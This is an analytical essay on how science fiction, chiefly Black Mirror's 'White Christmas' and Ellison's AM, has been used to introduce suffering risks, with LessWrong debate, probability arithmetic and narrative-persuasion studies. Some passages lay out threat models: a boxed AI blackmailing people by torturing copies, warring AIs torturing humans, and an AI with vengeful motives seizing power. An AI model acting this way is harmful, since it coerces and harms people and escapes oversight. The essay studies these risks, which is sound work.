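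Daniel didn't discuss this possibility, although his answer to the first audience question points towards it. He said the worst outcomes probably contain most of the expected suffering, just as a few wars and epidemics account for a large share of all deaths. One reply is that useful suffering could spread through a whole economy and last as long as it was useful, while a sadist would first have to win control of the economy. That seems a good reason to expect accidents to be much more common, but it doesn't show that malice is negligible, and nobody has the numbers to settle the matter.

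### Is Greta's case a conflict?

In some ways it looks like one. Matt's customer wants Greta's work, and she withholds it. According to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, Matt needs two attempts to get it, and Daniel left out the first. Matt puts her in a white room containing only a control panel and makes three weeks pass in seconds. She is traumatised but still refuses, so he does it again with six months, and she submits at once. In a strike or a siege, too, one side holds out while the other makes holding out harder.

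The resemblance ends there, because Greta has no power to bargain. She can't hurt Matt or leave, and a month of holding out takes less than a second of his time. In a war both sides suffer heavy losses, so each has a reason to settle, and there is usually some agreement that both would have preferred to fighting. Matt's customer doesn't need an agreement, because she can get everything she wants while giving up almost nothing. The outcome is negative-sum only in the sense that Greta loses far more than the customer gains, and if that were enough to make it a conflict, any act of exploitation would be one too.

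Slavery is a closer description. In Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014), the reviewer used that word and described the copy as serving an infinite sentence of meaningless chores. She also noticed that Matt is kinder to Harry, a shy man he coaches in seduction elsewhere in the episode, than to either of the copies. She attributed this to Harry being flesh and blood and the copies being disposable. This supports Daniel's view that Matt has no wish to see Greta suffer. He is like a salesman who wants to close the deal, and he doesn't see the copy as a person.

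Daniel's scheme has no obvious place for people like Matt, who knowingly cause suffering because it is useful to them. Greta's case might fit better under accident, next to the paperclip maximiser's subroutines, because she too is a component whose pain makes her useful, though she has a whole human mind. But she isn't voiceless, and Matt chose his method because it hurts. People like him, and the citizens of Omelas, also fall between Baumann's incidental and agential s-risks.

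Conflict would be the right word if the story had a second firm. Suppose two companies sell copied butlers. One gives its copies company, rest and something to read, which costs money. The other uses Matt's method and can undercut its rival, which must then treat its copies just as cruelly or go bankrupt. Both might prefer that neither tortured its copies, but neither can afford to stop alone. The conflict is between the companies, and the copies are only victims. Factory farming is much the same, in that farmers compete with one another and the chickens are the victims.

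This depends on torture being good for business, which there is some reason to doubt. *Mind Crimes* (2017), published on Sci-fi Interfaces about six months after Daniel's talk appeared online, argued that Matt's training would ruin the product. The copy is valuable because she knows what Greta likes. Once she works only to avoid another punishment, she will gradually stop asking what she would like and start asking what the real Greta "would punish least in this moment". The service would get worse, so a sensible manufacturer would avoid torture out of self-interest alone. This argument is more reassuring for jobs that need judgement and goodwill than for dull work, where the owner wants only obedience.

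The classification also matters in practice because the remedies differ. Daniel suggested that stronger international cooperation could make conflicts, and therefore s-risks, less likely. On stage he added that some work on AI policy might help by making a future with many competing AIs less likely. Neither would help Greta, whose trouble is that nobody with any power cares about her. He also told the Boston audience that if more people came to care about artificial minds, future decision makers would be less likely to create s-risks. That would help her, but he left it out of the written version, the only one in which he returns to Greta.

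### What Daniel left out

Daniel's summary doesn't mention that Greta's owner is the woman she was copied from. The real Greta is rich and fussy, and sends back her breakfast because the toast is slightly too brown. She has an operation so that a copy of her mind can run her house exactly as she likes it. At first the copy refuses to believe that she isn't the real person. Once the copy is trained, the real Greta wakes to her favourite music and, as Reactor's reviewer put it, doesn't give her double "a second thought".

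This would have strengthened Daniel's case. In the story, even the person whose memories and tastes the upload shares doesn't wonder what its life is like, though she could be expected to sympathise with it more than anyone else. Her indifference does as much harm as Matt's methods.

The larger omission is the end of the episode. Matt tells Greta's story to a man called Joe Potter in a snowbound cabin, where the two seem to have worked together for five years. Joe is disgusted that Matt tortured conscious programs for a living. Matt then coaxes Joe into telling him how he killed his former girlfriend's father with a snow globe and fled, and how her small daughter froze to death after going out into the snow to find help.

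Joe then learns that he is also a copy. The real Joe is in a police cell and has refused to confess, so the police had his mind copied and brought in Matt to question it. The copy's five years in the cabin took 70 minutes of real time. The police charge the real Joe. They free Matt, who was facing charges of his own, but register him as a sex offender, so he will see and hear everyone as static for the rest of his life.

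They also leave Joe's copy switched on. An officer sets its clock to a thousand years per minute and plays Wizzard's "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Everyday" on a loop. The same song was playing when Joe killed the old man. When the copy smashes the radio, another appears and plays the song more loudly. The officer in charge plans to switch it off after Christmas.

This scene differs from Greta's in a way that bears on Daniel's argument. Matt tortures Greta to get her to work, and stops when she agrees. The police already have what they wanted from Joe's copy, and nothing the copy does can make them stop. His torment doesn't deter anyone either, since nobody outside the station is likely to hear of it. Den of Geek's *Black Mirror’s Bittersweet Endings Are More Powerful Than Its Cruel Twists* described it as torture for crimes committed by "the biological original". A commenter on Reactor's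 review called it "casual cruelty".

If Daniel had opened with this scene, he would have illustrated the route to s-risks that he thought least likely. After watching a policeman turn a dial out of spite, the audience would have found it natural to think that s-risks need someone who wants others to suffer, and he would have spent part of the talk correcting that impression. The scene is also much closer to the traditional picture of hell, with a sinner, a punishment and no prospect of release. Daniel wanted to keep his subject away from that picture, and he insisted in the written version that the case for s-risks was not Pascal's wager. Greta's ordeal looks more like an abuse of labour, which is closer to the futures he had in mind.

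But the closing scene would also have raised a good objection to Daniel's argument. He described sadism and hatred as rare motivations, but the officer doesn't seem unusual. He wants a murderer to suffer, as many people do, and before he goes home he does something quick and easy to make it happen. In the past, anyone who wanted to torture a prisoner for a thousand years would have needed an institution, a staff and a way to keep the prisoner alive. If technology removed those obstacles, people might do it out of ordinary vindictiveness rather than extraordinary hatred. Someone who accepts this can still agree with Daniel that accidents are more likely, but has less reason to ignore malice.

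### How far one mind falls short

The two punishments and the questioning of Joe's copy use the same invention, a clock that runs faster inside the device than outside. The speeds are very different:

| Scene | Time inside | Time outside | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt questions Joe's copy | 5 years | 70 minutes | about 38,000 |
| Matt breaks Greta's copy | 6 months | 5 seconds (assumed) | about 3.2 million |
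| The police punish Joe's copy | 1,000 years | 1 minute | about 526 million |

Half a year is about 15.8 million seconds, and dividing that by five gives Greta's figure. Daniel said only that Matt waits a few seconds. Reactor's reviewer thought the wait was about a minute, which would reduce the speed-up to about 260,000 times.

Greta's suffering is still not large by Daniel's definition of an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor mentioned that people slaughtered 68 billion animals in a single year. Even if each animal had lived for only one month, together they would have lived about 5.7 billion years, some 11 billion times as long as Greta's confinement. An hour of her life may well have been worse than an hour of a chicken's, but not 11 billion times worse. And those animals account for only one year of farming, while the definition requires far more suffering than has occurred in all of history.

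Joe's copy comes much closer to the 5.7 billion years. Black Mirror Wiki puts a full day at 1,440,000 years. The reader who complained of casual cruelty guessed that the police would stay away for more than 3,300 minutes, or over three million years, and counted some 350 billion repetitions of the song. That is still less than a thousandth of the 5.7 billion years, but a single device left running would reach that total in about 11 years.

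A thousand such devices left on for a century would contain more than 50 trillion years of torment. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and if each had suffered for forty years, the total would be 4 trillion years. So the devices in a modest warehouse could contain more suffering than all of human history, though perhaps not more than wild animals have endured, since their numbers are far greater. If Daniel had wanted to show how an s-risk might come from something small, Joe's copy would have been a better example than Greta's.

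However, the warehouse would need far more computing power than its modest appearance suggests. Running a mind 526 million times faster takes about 526 million times as much computation per second, the same as running 526 million copies at ordinary speed. The fast clock is frightening because it lets the torturer finish quickly, but a given amount of suffering takes the same total computation whether one mind suffers quickly or many suffer slowly. Carrying out Daniel's instruction to multiply Greta would therefore create an enormous number of victims and require an enormous amount of computing power.

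Severity is harder to judge than scope. Daniel wanted s-risks to involve lives that are worse than not existing. Greta's six months in the white room surely qualify while they last, but then she goes back to making toast, and it isn't obvious that her life as a whole is worse than none. In Boston, a questioner pointed out that some beings might prefer to go on living even if most of their experiences were bad. Daniel answered that there would often be practical reasons to respect such a preference. He still found it implausible that suffering could never be worse than nonexistence, since almost anyone would choose an hour of dreamless sleep over an hour of torture. By that test, Greta would have been better off asleep for those six months. Nobody in the story asks her about the years of servitude that follow, and the test is less useful for judging them.

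Daniel named artificial sentience and superintelligent AI as two technologies that could make s-risks possible. Greta illustrates the first well. He expected the second to bring other powers, including the ability to settle space and fill it with minds. The cosmic scale would come from superintelligent AI, which plays no part in "White Christmas".

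## When did the torturing computer AM and digital hells enter the discussion of s-risk?

Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" and Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), in which whole societies run artificial hells, are works of science fiction that go further than the last scene of "White Christmas". Both entered the discussion of s-risks in 2017, but not through introductions for newcomers. A sceptic mentioned Banks's novel in a comment on LessWrong, and Ellison's story appeared in a footnote.

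In Ellison's story, the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a computer to run a world war. The American one becomes sentient, absorbs the other two and calls itself AM. It hates humans because they gave it a mind and enormous power but no freedom to move or create. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive underground to torture. After 109 years, the narrator, Ted, helps to kill the other four to end their suffering. AM then turns him into a soft, slow creature that has no mouth and can't harm itself.

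This is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but AM's torture chamber is far too small to be an s-risk. Five people suffer for 109 years each, a total of 545 years. Ted alone would have to suffer for 4 trillion years, about 290 times the age of the universe, to match the rough estimate for all of human history in the comparison with Joe's copy. If AM had kept alive the entire population of 1967, about 3.5 billion people, their suffering would have passed that total in roughly 1,100 years.

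The Hells in Banks's *Surface Detail* are much closer to an s-risk. Many civilisations run them as virtual afterlives that torment the copied minds of the dead, and one species uses the threat of Hell to keep its people obedient. Supporters and opponents have been fighting a simulated war for decades over whether the Hells may continue. The Hells depend on people who want to punish, but about 70 per cent of them run on hardware owned by Joiler Veppers, a rich man who hosts them only for the money. He has no strong feelings about the prisoners and secretly arranges an attack on his own machines to get out of his contracts.

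### Hell on LessWrong

Members of LessWrong had worried about AIs that torture people long before they had the term "s-risk". The notorious case was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 about a future AI that would punish those who foresaw it but didn't help to build it. Sotala later summed up the reaction as "Let's Never Talk About This Again". Wei Dai, another long-standing member, recalled some discussion of astronomical suffering in 2012 and said that a search for "hell simulations" would find more. Sotala argued that nobody had concluded from this that such risks deserved work of their own.

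He made these remarks in the discussion of Daniel's talk, which he had linked to on 20 June 2017. The link has 106 comments, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*. The member cousin_it called it the most important thing they had read on the site in a long time, and thought Scott Alexander had seen the problem before everyone else in his web novel *Unsong*. In the novel, the philosopher Peter Singer appears as a character and declares that destroying Hell is the most important task for effective altruists. Hell in *Unsong* is literal, and is run by a demon called Thamiel.

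Another reader asked whether s-risks were basically "hellscapes, situations of unimaginable suffering". A member called Viliam answered that an AI would need a good model of human values to make people suffer as much as possible, but that an astronomical amount of suffering requires much less. Filling a great deal of space with people who live in bad conditions and can't escape would be enough. "Instead of Thamiel, imagine immortal Pol Pot with space travel," Viliam wrote, replacing a fictional demon with a real dictator. The correction is fair, and many later introductions also explained s-risks through real examples rather than fictional ones.

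*Surface Detail*, Banks's 2010 novel about a war over virtual hells, came up when two members were arguing about who had thought of s-risks first. One pointed to Tomasik's 2011 forum post "A few dystopic future scenarios", and Lumifer mentioned the novel in reply, only to show that the idea wasn't new. Lumifer didn't support the cause, and elsewhere in the discussion called Daniel's comparison of s-risks with factory farming "a direct ticket to the loony bin".

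Daniel also changed his text in response to the discussion. One reader complained of having to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was, and said they had lost interest by then, "mainly because generalizing from fiction is not useful". Tomasik pointed out that the first sentence under the title slide already gave a short definition. Daniel still added a full one at the top, and the version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site still has a definition there.

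### Do hells matter more than accidents?

The most substantial dispute in the comments was whether hells are the right thing to fear. One commenter argued that even a negative utilitarian should care only about "optimized suffering", meaning resources arranged to produce as much suffering as possible. They could see only one of the routes Daniel had described, conflict, leading to it. Their best idea for preventing it was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, and they added that almost all s-risks come about because some civilisations hate suffering. The reasoning seems to be that a threat to build a hell works only on someone who can't bear the thought of it.

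Gloor, by contrast, was discussing futures in which people almost succeed in building an AI that shares human values. He expected those futures to be extremely bad by present standards, but he thought that most of the suffering in them would be accidental and "comparatively unoptimized". This is the disagreement over malice and accident again, and it depends on the same unknown, which is how much worse a purpose-built hell would be than an economy of the same size that causes suffering by accident.

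Althaus, who wrote the 2016 article with Gloor, used fiction for a different purpose in the same discussion, to support the article's claim that human ideas of the good are complicated and easy to miss, which would make terrible futures easier to reach than wonderful ones. He said one sign of this was that "even the most untalented writer" can invent a convincing dystopia, whereas hardly anyone can describe a utopia in concrete detail.

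The observation about writers seems right, and it supports the claim that good futures are more complicated than bad ones. It gives weaker support to the claim that bad futures are more likely, because people don't pick futures at random. They try to remove the failures that would ruin their lives, and they have good reason to keep trying. Althaus partly acknowledged this when he wrote that the comparison holds only if all else is equal, and that all else is not equal.

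### AM in a footnote

In July 2017, Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks and did not belong to FRI, drew up his own catalogue in *Mini map of s-risks*. Unlike FRI's writers, he gave most of his space to torment. His ways for an AI to go wrong include:

- Roko's basilisk.
- A hacker's joke, in which the person who creates the first powerful AI is a fifteen-year-old who gives it stupid goals for fun.
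- "Indexical blackmail", in which an AI confined to a box makes many copies of you and threatens to torture them, so that you can't be sure you aren't one of the copies.
- A war between two AIs, one of which tortures humans because the other cares about them.

Turchin's scale of severity ends with a superintelligence that keeps upgrading its victim so that the suffering can grow forever. This is close to what AM does to Ted, but Turchin didn't mention Ellison. The only story in his catalogue is Vladimir Nabokov's "Terror", which he used to illustrate the feeling that life has no meaning. A reader replied that he had left out several of the s-risks FRI had concentrated on. The ones the reader named, such as the spread of wild animals to other planets, don't require a torturer.

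Sotala and Gloor mentioned AM in a footnote that December. This was the first dated use of AM in connection with s-risks, and it came from insiders, since Gloor worked for FRI. But they did not explain the story's plot, and none of the other introductory texts of those years mentions AM, so AM played no part in introducing the term "s-risk".

The next clear appearance is in a comment on *Q: How to cope with the possibility of immense suffering?*, a LessWrong post. An anxious reader wrote that language models such as GPT-4 sometimes say they are in pain, and asked whether models that can feel pain could also feel the urge to take revenge. The reader thought this was "pretty much the same scenario" as Ellison's. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the comment was written at least five years after the footnote. Other people may well have made the comparison in between.

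The reader wasn't trying to explain s-risks to anyone and gave no sign of belonging to FRI's successor or to the Center for Reducing Suffering. They wanted reassurance, and there is some. A system that learned to write from human texts will sometimes write that it is in pain, whether or not it feels anything, because people write such things. Even if it did feel pain, that would not mean it wanted revenge, which also requires a lasting grievance against somebody. Ellison gave AM both pain and a grievance. AM is conscious, remembers who confined it, and hates them for it.

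AM suits this kind of worry because its victims were alive when the machine took over, whereas Greta is an upload and the minds in Tomasik's scenarios mostly belong to a distant future. Some later LessWrong users asked about people alive today. In March 2023 one asked how likely it is that an artificial general intelligence will end up torturing us, and in February 2025 another asked for the probability of "s-risks to contemporary humans". Anyone worried about that has good reason to think of Ellison. Althaus and Gloor, however, weigh suffering on a cosmic scale, where the fate of people now alive counts for very little.

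The Center on Long-Term Risk has since described a machine rather like AM, without drawing on the story. In the organisation's 2023 beginner's guide, DiGiovanni suggests that AI agents might acquire "vengeful motivations" through selection pressures similar to those that made humans vengeful. Such an AI could cause an s-risk if it gained enough power to stop others from interfering. This is a more careful account than Ellison's of where the hatred might come from. Ellison's machine resents being a machine, whereas DiGiovanni's explanation requires only that a tendency to retaliate was useful during the AI's development.

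### Introductions after 2019

Most people who have introduced s-risks to the public since 2019 have used history and farming instead of torment fiction. In October 2020, BBC Future published "The grim fate that could be 'worse than extinction'", an article by Di Minardi, a journalist from outside the field, about a totalitarian state that new technology makes permanent. Dictators had also become more prominent within the field, because Althaus and Baumann published work that year on the danger of malevolent people in power.

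DiGiovanni cites that work and compares possible future cruelty to the systematic cruelty of past dictators. His other main example is factory farming, which he says plausibly caused a large share of all the suffering in Earth's history. The dictators illustrate deliberate s-risks and factory farming illustrates incidental ones, the two main kinds in Baumann's classification. In 2017, Daniel had treated deliberate cruelty as a tiny part of the problem. By 2023, insiders regularly included it in their explanations, but they used real dictators as the example, not AM.

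Baumann's book, *Avoiding the Worst*, appeared in October 2022. By then he had moved to the Center for Reducing Suffering, and in it he repeated his 2017 view that s-risks are likely enough to matter.

Benjamin Hilton was more sceptical in his 2022 profile of s-risks for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. He begins with a dictatorship under which people suffer indefinitely, then asks what would happen if it gained the ability to settle space. He names factory farming, wild animal suffering and slavery as precedents, and gladiator fights as an example of violent entertainment. He guesses that futures worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself, but adds that this is hard to know because the subject is so neglected. He estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working on it.

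Hilton tells no story himself, but he puts Daniel's talk first on his reading list. Baumann also recommends it to newcomers in his FAQ. Greta therefore remains part of the usual introduction to the subject, and readers who follow either recommendation will meet her within a few minutes. Neither text refers readers to AM or to Banks's Hells.

### The video and its use of science fiction

Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers, released *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction* in May 2024. Allen Liu wrote most of the script, which had won a contest run by the channel. The video was made outside the s-risk organisations, but several people whose work it cites gave comments.

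Liu and his colleagues expected viewers to think that s-risks sound like science fiction, and they answered with a different use of fiction. They cited H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), in which bombs made from artificial radioactive elements destroy hundreds of cities, to show that people first imagined some of the risks we now take seriously, such as nuclear war, in stories. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses an idea because it has appeared in a story, but it does little to show whether a particular idea is likely, because many more writers imagined things that never came true.

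The scenarios in the video come from Baumann's introduction. The first is galaxies under tyrants who are constantly at war, and the second is industries as cruel as the worst factory farms on planets in billions of galaxies. The third is a computer program that accidentally ends up in terrible pain and that someone copies onto billions of computers. This program resembles Ted more than anything else in these introductions does, since it can't speak and nobody will release it. But no AM is tormenting it, because its misery is a mistake that nobody has noticed, and someone who did notice could switch it off.

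The comments under the video show that viewers still disagree about the two pictures of s-risk. One suggested getting rid of the subject's "sci-fi" air by having everybody agree that factory farming is already an s-risk. Others objected that a century of farming can't compare with hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering. Another strongly disagreed because they thought factory farming was insignificant compared with "digital consciousnesses being essentially trapped in hell". A different viewer was surprised that the video left out cooperation between AI systems, a priority of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

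Hell has also appeared in post titles. In May 2023, Dawn Drescher posted "Why are we so complacent about AI hell?" on LessWrong, where it received 101 comments. When Drescher's question came up on the EA Forum, one user replied that s-risk work in practice means writing papers and open-source game theory simulations, which is far less upsetting than the name suggests. James Miller's "AI Doomers Should Raise Hell" followed in October 2025 and scored minus 2.

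The organisations have turned to teaching. In December 2025, the Center for Reducing Suffering invited applications for an introductory fellowship on s-risks, and in May 2026 it announced a six-week online course on suffering-focused ethics for that summer. The Center on Long-Term Risk advertised a summer research fellowship in March 2026. Newcomers can now spend weeks with people who work on the subject, rather than hearing a single talk with a few slides of Greta, as Daniel's audience in Boston did.

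## Does a vivid story mislead people about how likely such a future is?

The LessWrong reader who complained to Daniel about generalising from fiction was raising an old objection on the site. Yudkowsky had made it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. People commit the fallacy when they draw conclusions about the real world from things a writer invented for a story.

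Yudkowsky wrote that when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first responded with a comparison to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nobody claimed these stories were true, so he had to explain why they were still a bad starting point.

Part of his answer was that storytellers choose what makes a good story. He quoted Bostrom's remark that films hardly ever show humankind suddenly going extinct, though this may be much more likely than human heroes defeating a robot army. Torment fiction probably has a similar bias. A program that suffers without anyone noticing would make dull television, so writers prefer victims who can speak and torturers whom the audience can hate.

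He also argued that a story can't express uncertainty. To show this, he wrote a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A real author has to choose one weapon and make hundreds of other choices, each of which makes the story less likely to come true.

Yudkowsky measured in bits how much evidence it takes to single out one future. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. He called the future in *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition. Someone with 98 bits of evidence for it would have narrowed 2^100 possibilities down to four, and two more bits would settle the matter. So nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the possibility, and people who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skip that step.

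Yudkowsky's last point, about memory, was that a film "is not believed, but it is cognitively available", so people treat it as if it were a historical case from some other planet. He admitted to doing this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a person who didn't exist.

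### What Daniel changed, and what he kept

The reader had also complained that the talk lacked a definition, so Daniel added one at the top. Nobody replied to the objection about fiction, and Greta's story still comes right after the talk's two introductory paragraphs.

Daniel partly answered this in the talk. In the written version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, he says it is "virtually certain" that Greta's story won't happen. That is enough for anyone who might have taken the story as a forecast, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about memory, which concerns people who know the story is invented.

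Daniel comes closest to the fallacy later in the written version, when he uses Matt to show that s-risks don't require malice and then says that there is "also plenty of actual evidence" in history. The word "also" wrongly implies that Matt's motives are evidence. Matt lacks malice because Charlie Brooker wrote him that way, and another writer could have made him a sadist. Daniel evidently knew the difference, since he wrote "actual". His argument would have been just as strong without Matt.

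### The case for giving people a picture

Daniel's best defence is that people start with the opposite bias. Many of his listeners would think it absurd to worry about suffering on a cosmic scale when we can't yet send people to Mars, and he said this had been his own first reaction. But psychologists have found that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened, so he concluded that we systematically underestimate the likelihood of such events unless we are careful.

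Althaus and Gloor described other reasons to expect low estimates. People tend to overrate the chance of good events and underrate the chance and severity of bad ones. Thinking about vast amounts of suffering is also unpleasant, and doing so regularly can be demotivating or even depressing.

If this is right, a vivid story might correct a mistake, but it could also overcorrect. Suppose the right estimate for some kind of s-risk is 1 per cent and a listener begins at 0.01 per cent. Greta's story might move that listener to 1 per cent or to 20 per cent, and nothing in the story would show which was better. Daniel didn't ask his audience to base an estimate on the story. He asked them to examine their first reaction and then discussed whether artificial sentience and superintelligent AI are plausible, which is the right way to arrive at an estimate.

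People may also need a picture for practical reasons. In the questions after the talk, the moderator told Daniel that people were trying to see how they could work on the problem without a concrete sense of how it might arise. A definition based on scope and severity doesn't help them much to picture how it might arise.

Science fiction can also make people take a risk less seriously. A LessWrong member who had given a talk on "berserkers", the self-replicating killing machines of Fred Saberhagen's novels, noticed that some listeners didn't take the possibility that such machines exist very seriously, though they might worry about other risks to humanity. The member suggested mentioning fiction only when it is directly relevant, there is a valid reason to give it credit, and it doesn't bias people too much. Greta's story meets the first condition because it explains what an upload is, and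 the second because Daniel had borrowed Brooker's plot. Whether it meets the third is an empirical question.

### How the probabilities add up

Althaus and Gloor argued separately that people underrate s-risks. They said that a prediction of vast suffering from powerful AI without compassion is disjunctive, meaning that it comes true if any one of many scenarios does. Baumann relied on the same point a year later. Althaus and Gloor cited a 1993 paper by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter on the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone. This is an error because every case of A is also a case of "A or B".

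If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4 per cent. The chance that at least one happens is therefore about 9.6 per cent, nearly ten times the chance of any single scenario.

Details have the opposite effect. Daniel's version of Greta's story requires at least five things to be true:

- People can copy human minds into computers.
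- The copies can suffer.
- Companies sell the copies as servants.
- Some copies refuse to work.
- Trainers break them by isolating them in speeded-up time.

If each of these five details has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 3.1 per cent. In Yudkowsky's terms, each detail lowers the probability by one bit. Without the last two, the chance rises to 12.5 per cent, though little of the story is left. A listener who finds the full version more believable because it is more vivid makes the opposite mistake to the one Althaus and Gloor describe.

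So Daniel was right in principle to say that this scenario almost certainly won't happen but that something like it might, because one detailed story is less likely than the large class of possibilities it belongs to. Still, he told only one story from that class, and it is hard for an audience to take the others as seriously.

The figure of 9.6 per cent depends on the assumption that the scenarios are independent, which s-risk scenarios are not. Most of the ones Daniel considered plausible involve artificial sentience. If no computer program can ever suffer, they all fail together. The table gives the chance of at least one of ten scenarios, each of which has a 1 per cent chance in every row:

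| How the ten scenarios are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 10% |
| They are independent | 9.6% |
| All need a shared condition that has a 10% chance | 6.5% |
| All need a shared condition that has a 2% chance | 2.0% |
| They all happen or none does | 1% |

Each scenario has a 10 per cent chance in the third row, and a 50 per cent chance in the fourth, if the shared condition holds. The total can never exceed the probability of the shared condition, however many scenarios somebody adds. Althaus and Gloor's argument has such a condition, the existence of an extremely powerful AI with alien values and no compassion. It can show that s-risks are likely if people build such an AI, but not that people are likely to build one.

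The total is also only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If each of the ten independent scenarios has a probability of 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the total falls from 9.6 per cent to 1 per cent. Someone who imagined a hundred independent scenarios and gave each a probability of 1 per cent would get a total of 63 per cent, but that would mostly reflect how easy it is to assign 1 per cent to a scenario. People rarely distinguish between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand when they guess, yet using the lower figure for all hundred scenarios would reduce the total to about 1 per cent.

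Stories could do the most damage when people estimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Althaus and Gloor quoted Robyn Dawes and Reid Hastie, who explained the disjunction fallacy by saying that anything that makes people underestimate the probability of the separate events, such as difficulty in imagining them, may make them underestimate the total too. By the same reasoning, ten gripping stories could make the separate events too easy to imagine, and a reader could then overestimate the total even after adding the numbers correctly.

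### Experiments on imagining and on stories

Psychologists have tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments, the first with 97 undergraduates. Before the 1976 US presidential election, some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Participants were more likely to predict the result they had imagined, even though imagining it gave them no new information about the voters.

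Later researchers found the same effect when people imagined winning a prize or committing a crime. But Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues reported in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2012) that the effect can be reversed. Students read about an illness supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while imagining the vague ones made them think it less likely.

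This result supports both sides. It fits Daniel's view that people underrate what they can't picture. It also suggests that asking an audience to imagine the suffering of a program with no face or voice could backfire, because they would find it hard and take that as a sign that it won't happen. Greta, a woman alone in a white room, is easy to picture. If the effect carries over, her story would raise estimates for uploads but leave estimates for suffering subroutines unchanged or lower them. Daniel was at least as worried about minds that can't communicate and most needed help conveying that risk, but the story probably helps least with it.

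In these studies, people imagined the events themselves. The best-known work on stories is Green and Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). "Transportation" is their word for absorption in a story, when the reader's attention, feelings and mental images are all focused on it. They measured it with 15 questions, such as whether the reader's mind wandered, and scores could range from 15 to 105.

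Participants in three of the four experiments read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The first experiment had 97 participants, and those who were more absorbed held beliefs that agreed more with the story and thought better of its protagonists. The second had 69, and the more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the story. The third, with 274, confirmed the effect on beliefs. In the fourth, 258 people read a different story, about a boy and his dog on an ice island, and instructions that made readers less absorbed also made their beliefs agree less with the story.

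In Green and Brock's experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to its influence on readers. Disclaimers, such as Daniel's remark that Greta's ordeal "did not really happen", may therefore do little to reduce that influence. Green and Brock suggested that absorbed readers are less motivated or less able to disbelieve what they read.

There are two reasons not to apply this directly to the Boston talk. First, only the fourth experiment succeeded in changing how absorbed people were. In the other three, which had 440 of the 698 participants, people may have been more absorbed because they already leaned towards the story's view. Second, Daniel's retelling lasts only a few sentences and is followed by a long argument, so it probably absorbed few listeners except those who remembered the episode.

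Later results are mixed. At least two other teams changed how absorbed people were in a story without a matching change in how far it persuaded them. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, used the same messages and measures with three groups: a large national sample of American adults, American state legislators, and volunteers from an online research platform. The effects on absorption and on the urge to argue back differed between groups in both direction and size. A result from undergraduates in Ohio is therefore a poor guide to an audience of effective altruists in Boston, who had come to hear arguments and were used to criticizing them.

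It is also unclear how long any effect lasts. In a review of this research, Green and Appel (2024) wrote that stories change people "at least temporarily". A temporary change might matter little for someone who hears one talk and forgets it, but more for someone who decides that week what to work on.

The most encouraging evidence for Daniel comes from the pandemic. Alyssa Sinclair and her colleagues found that pairing facts with imagined consequences made people's perception of the risk from COVID-19 more accurate, according to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. But the researchers could compare people's estimates with real infection figures. No such figures exist for s-risks, so a speaker who combines a vivid story with facts about the far future has no accurate estimate of the risk to include.

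None of these experiments used an s-risk scenario, and there seems to be no published experiment that did. The closest thing to evidence is one EA Forum user's hunch that people who have read *Surface Detail* are likely to take s-risks seriously and that others mostly aren't. Even if that is true, the novel may not be the cause, because people who choose to read a long book about virtual hells were probably already more open to the idea.

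A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to see either Daniel's talk as he gave it or the same talk with battery hens in place of Greta, then ask both groups how likely s-risks are and how much of the danger comes from malice, accident and conflict. My guess is that the first group would think more about uploads, but that the overall estimates would differ only slightly, since most of the talk would be the same.

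### Pascal's wager

Daniel warned against two ways of reasoning, the first only in the written version of his talk. There he says the one thing to remember about the probability of s-risks is this: "This is not Pascal's wager!" Pascal, a seventeenth-century French philosopher, considered the argument that people should follow religious commands even if they think God very unlikely to exist, because hell is so bad that no risk of it is worth taking.

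Daniel objected that this rests on "one arbitrarily selected ancient collection of books". Nobody can show that one kind of hell is more probable than another, such as a hell for people who believe for selfish reasons. He said worries about s-risks come from our best scientific theories and general knowledge of the world. The uncertainty is large, but a careful person could still conclude that the probability is not negligible.

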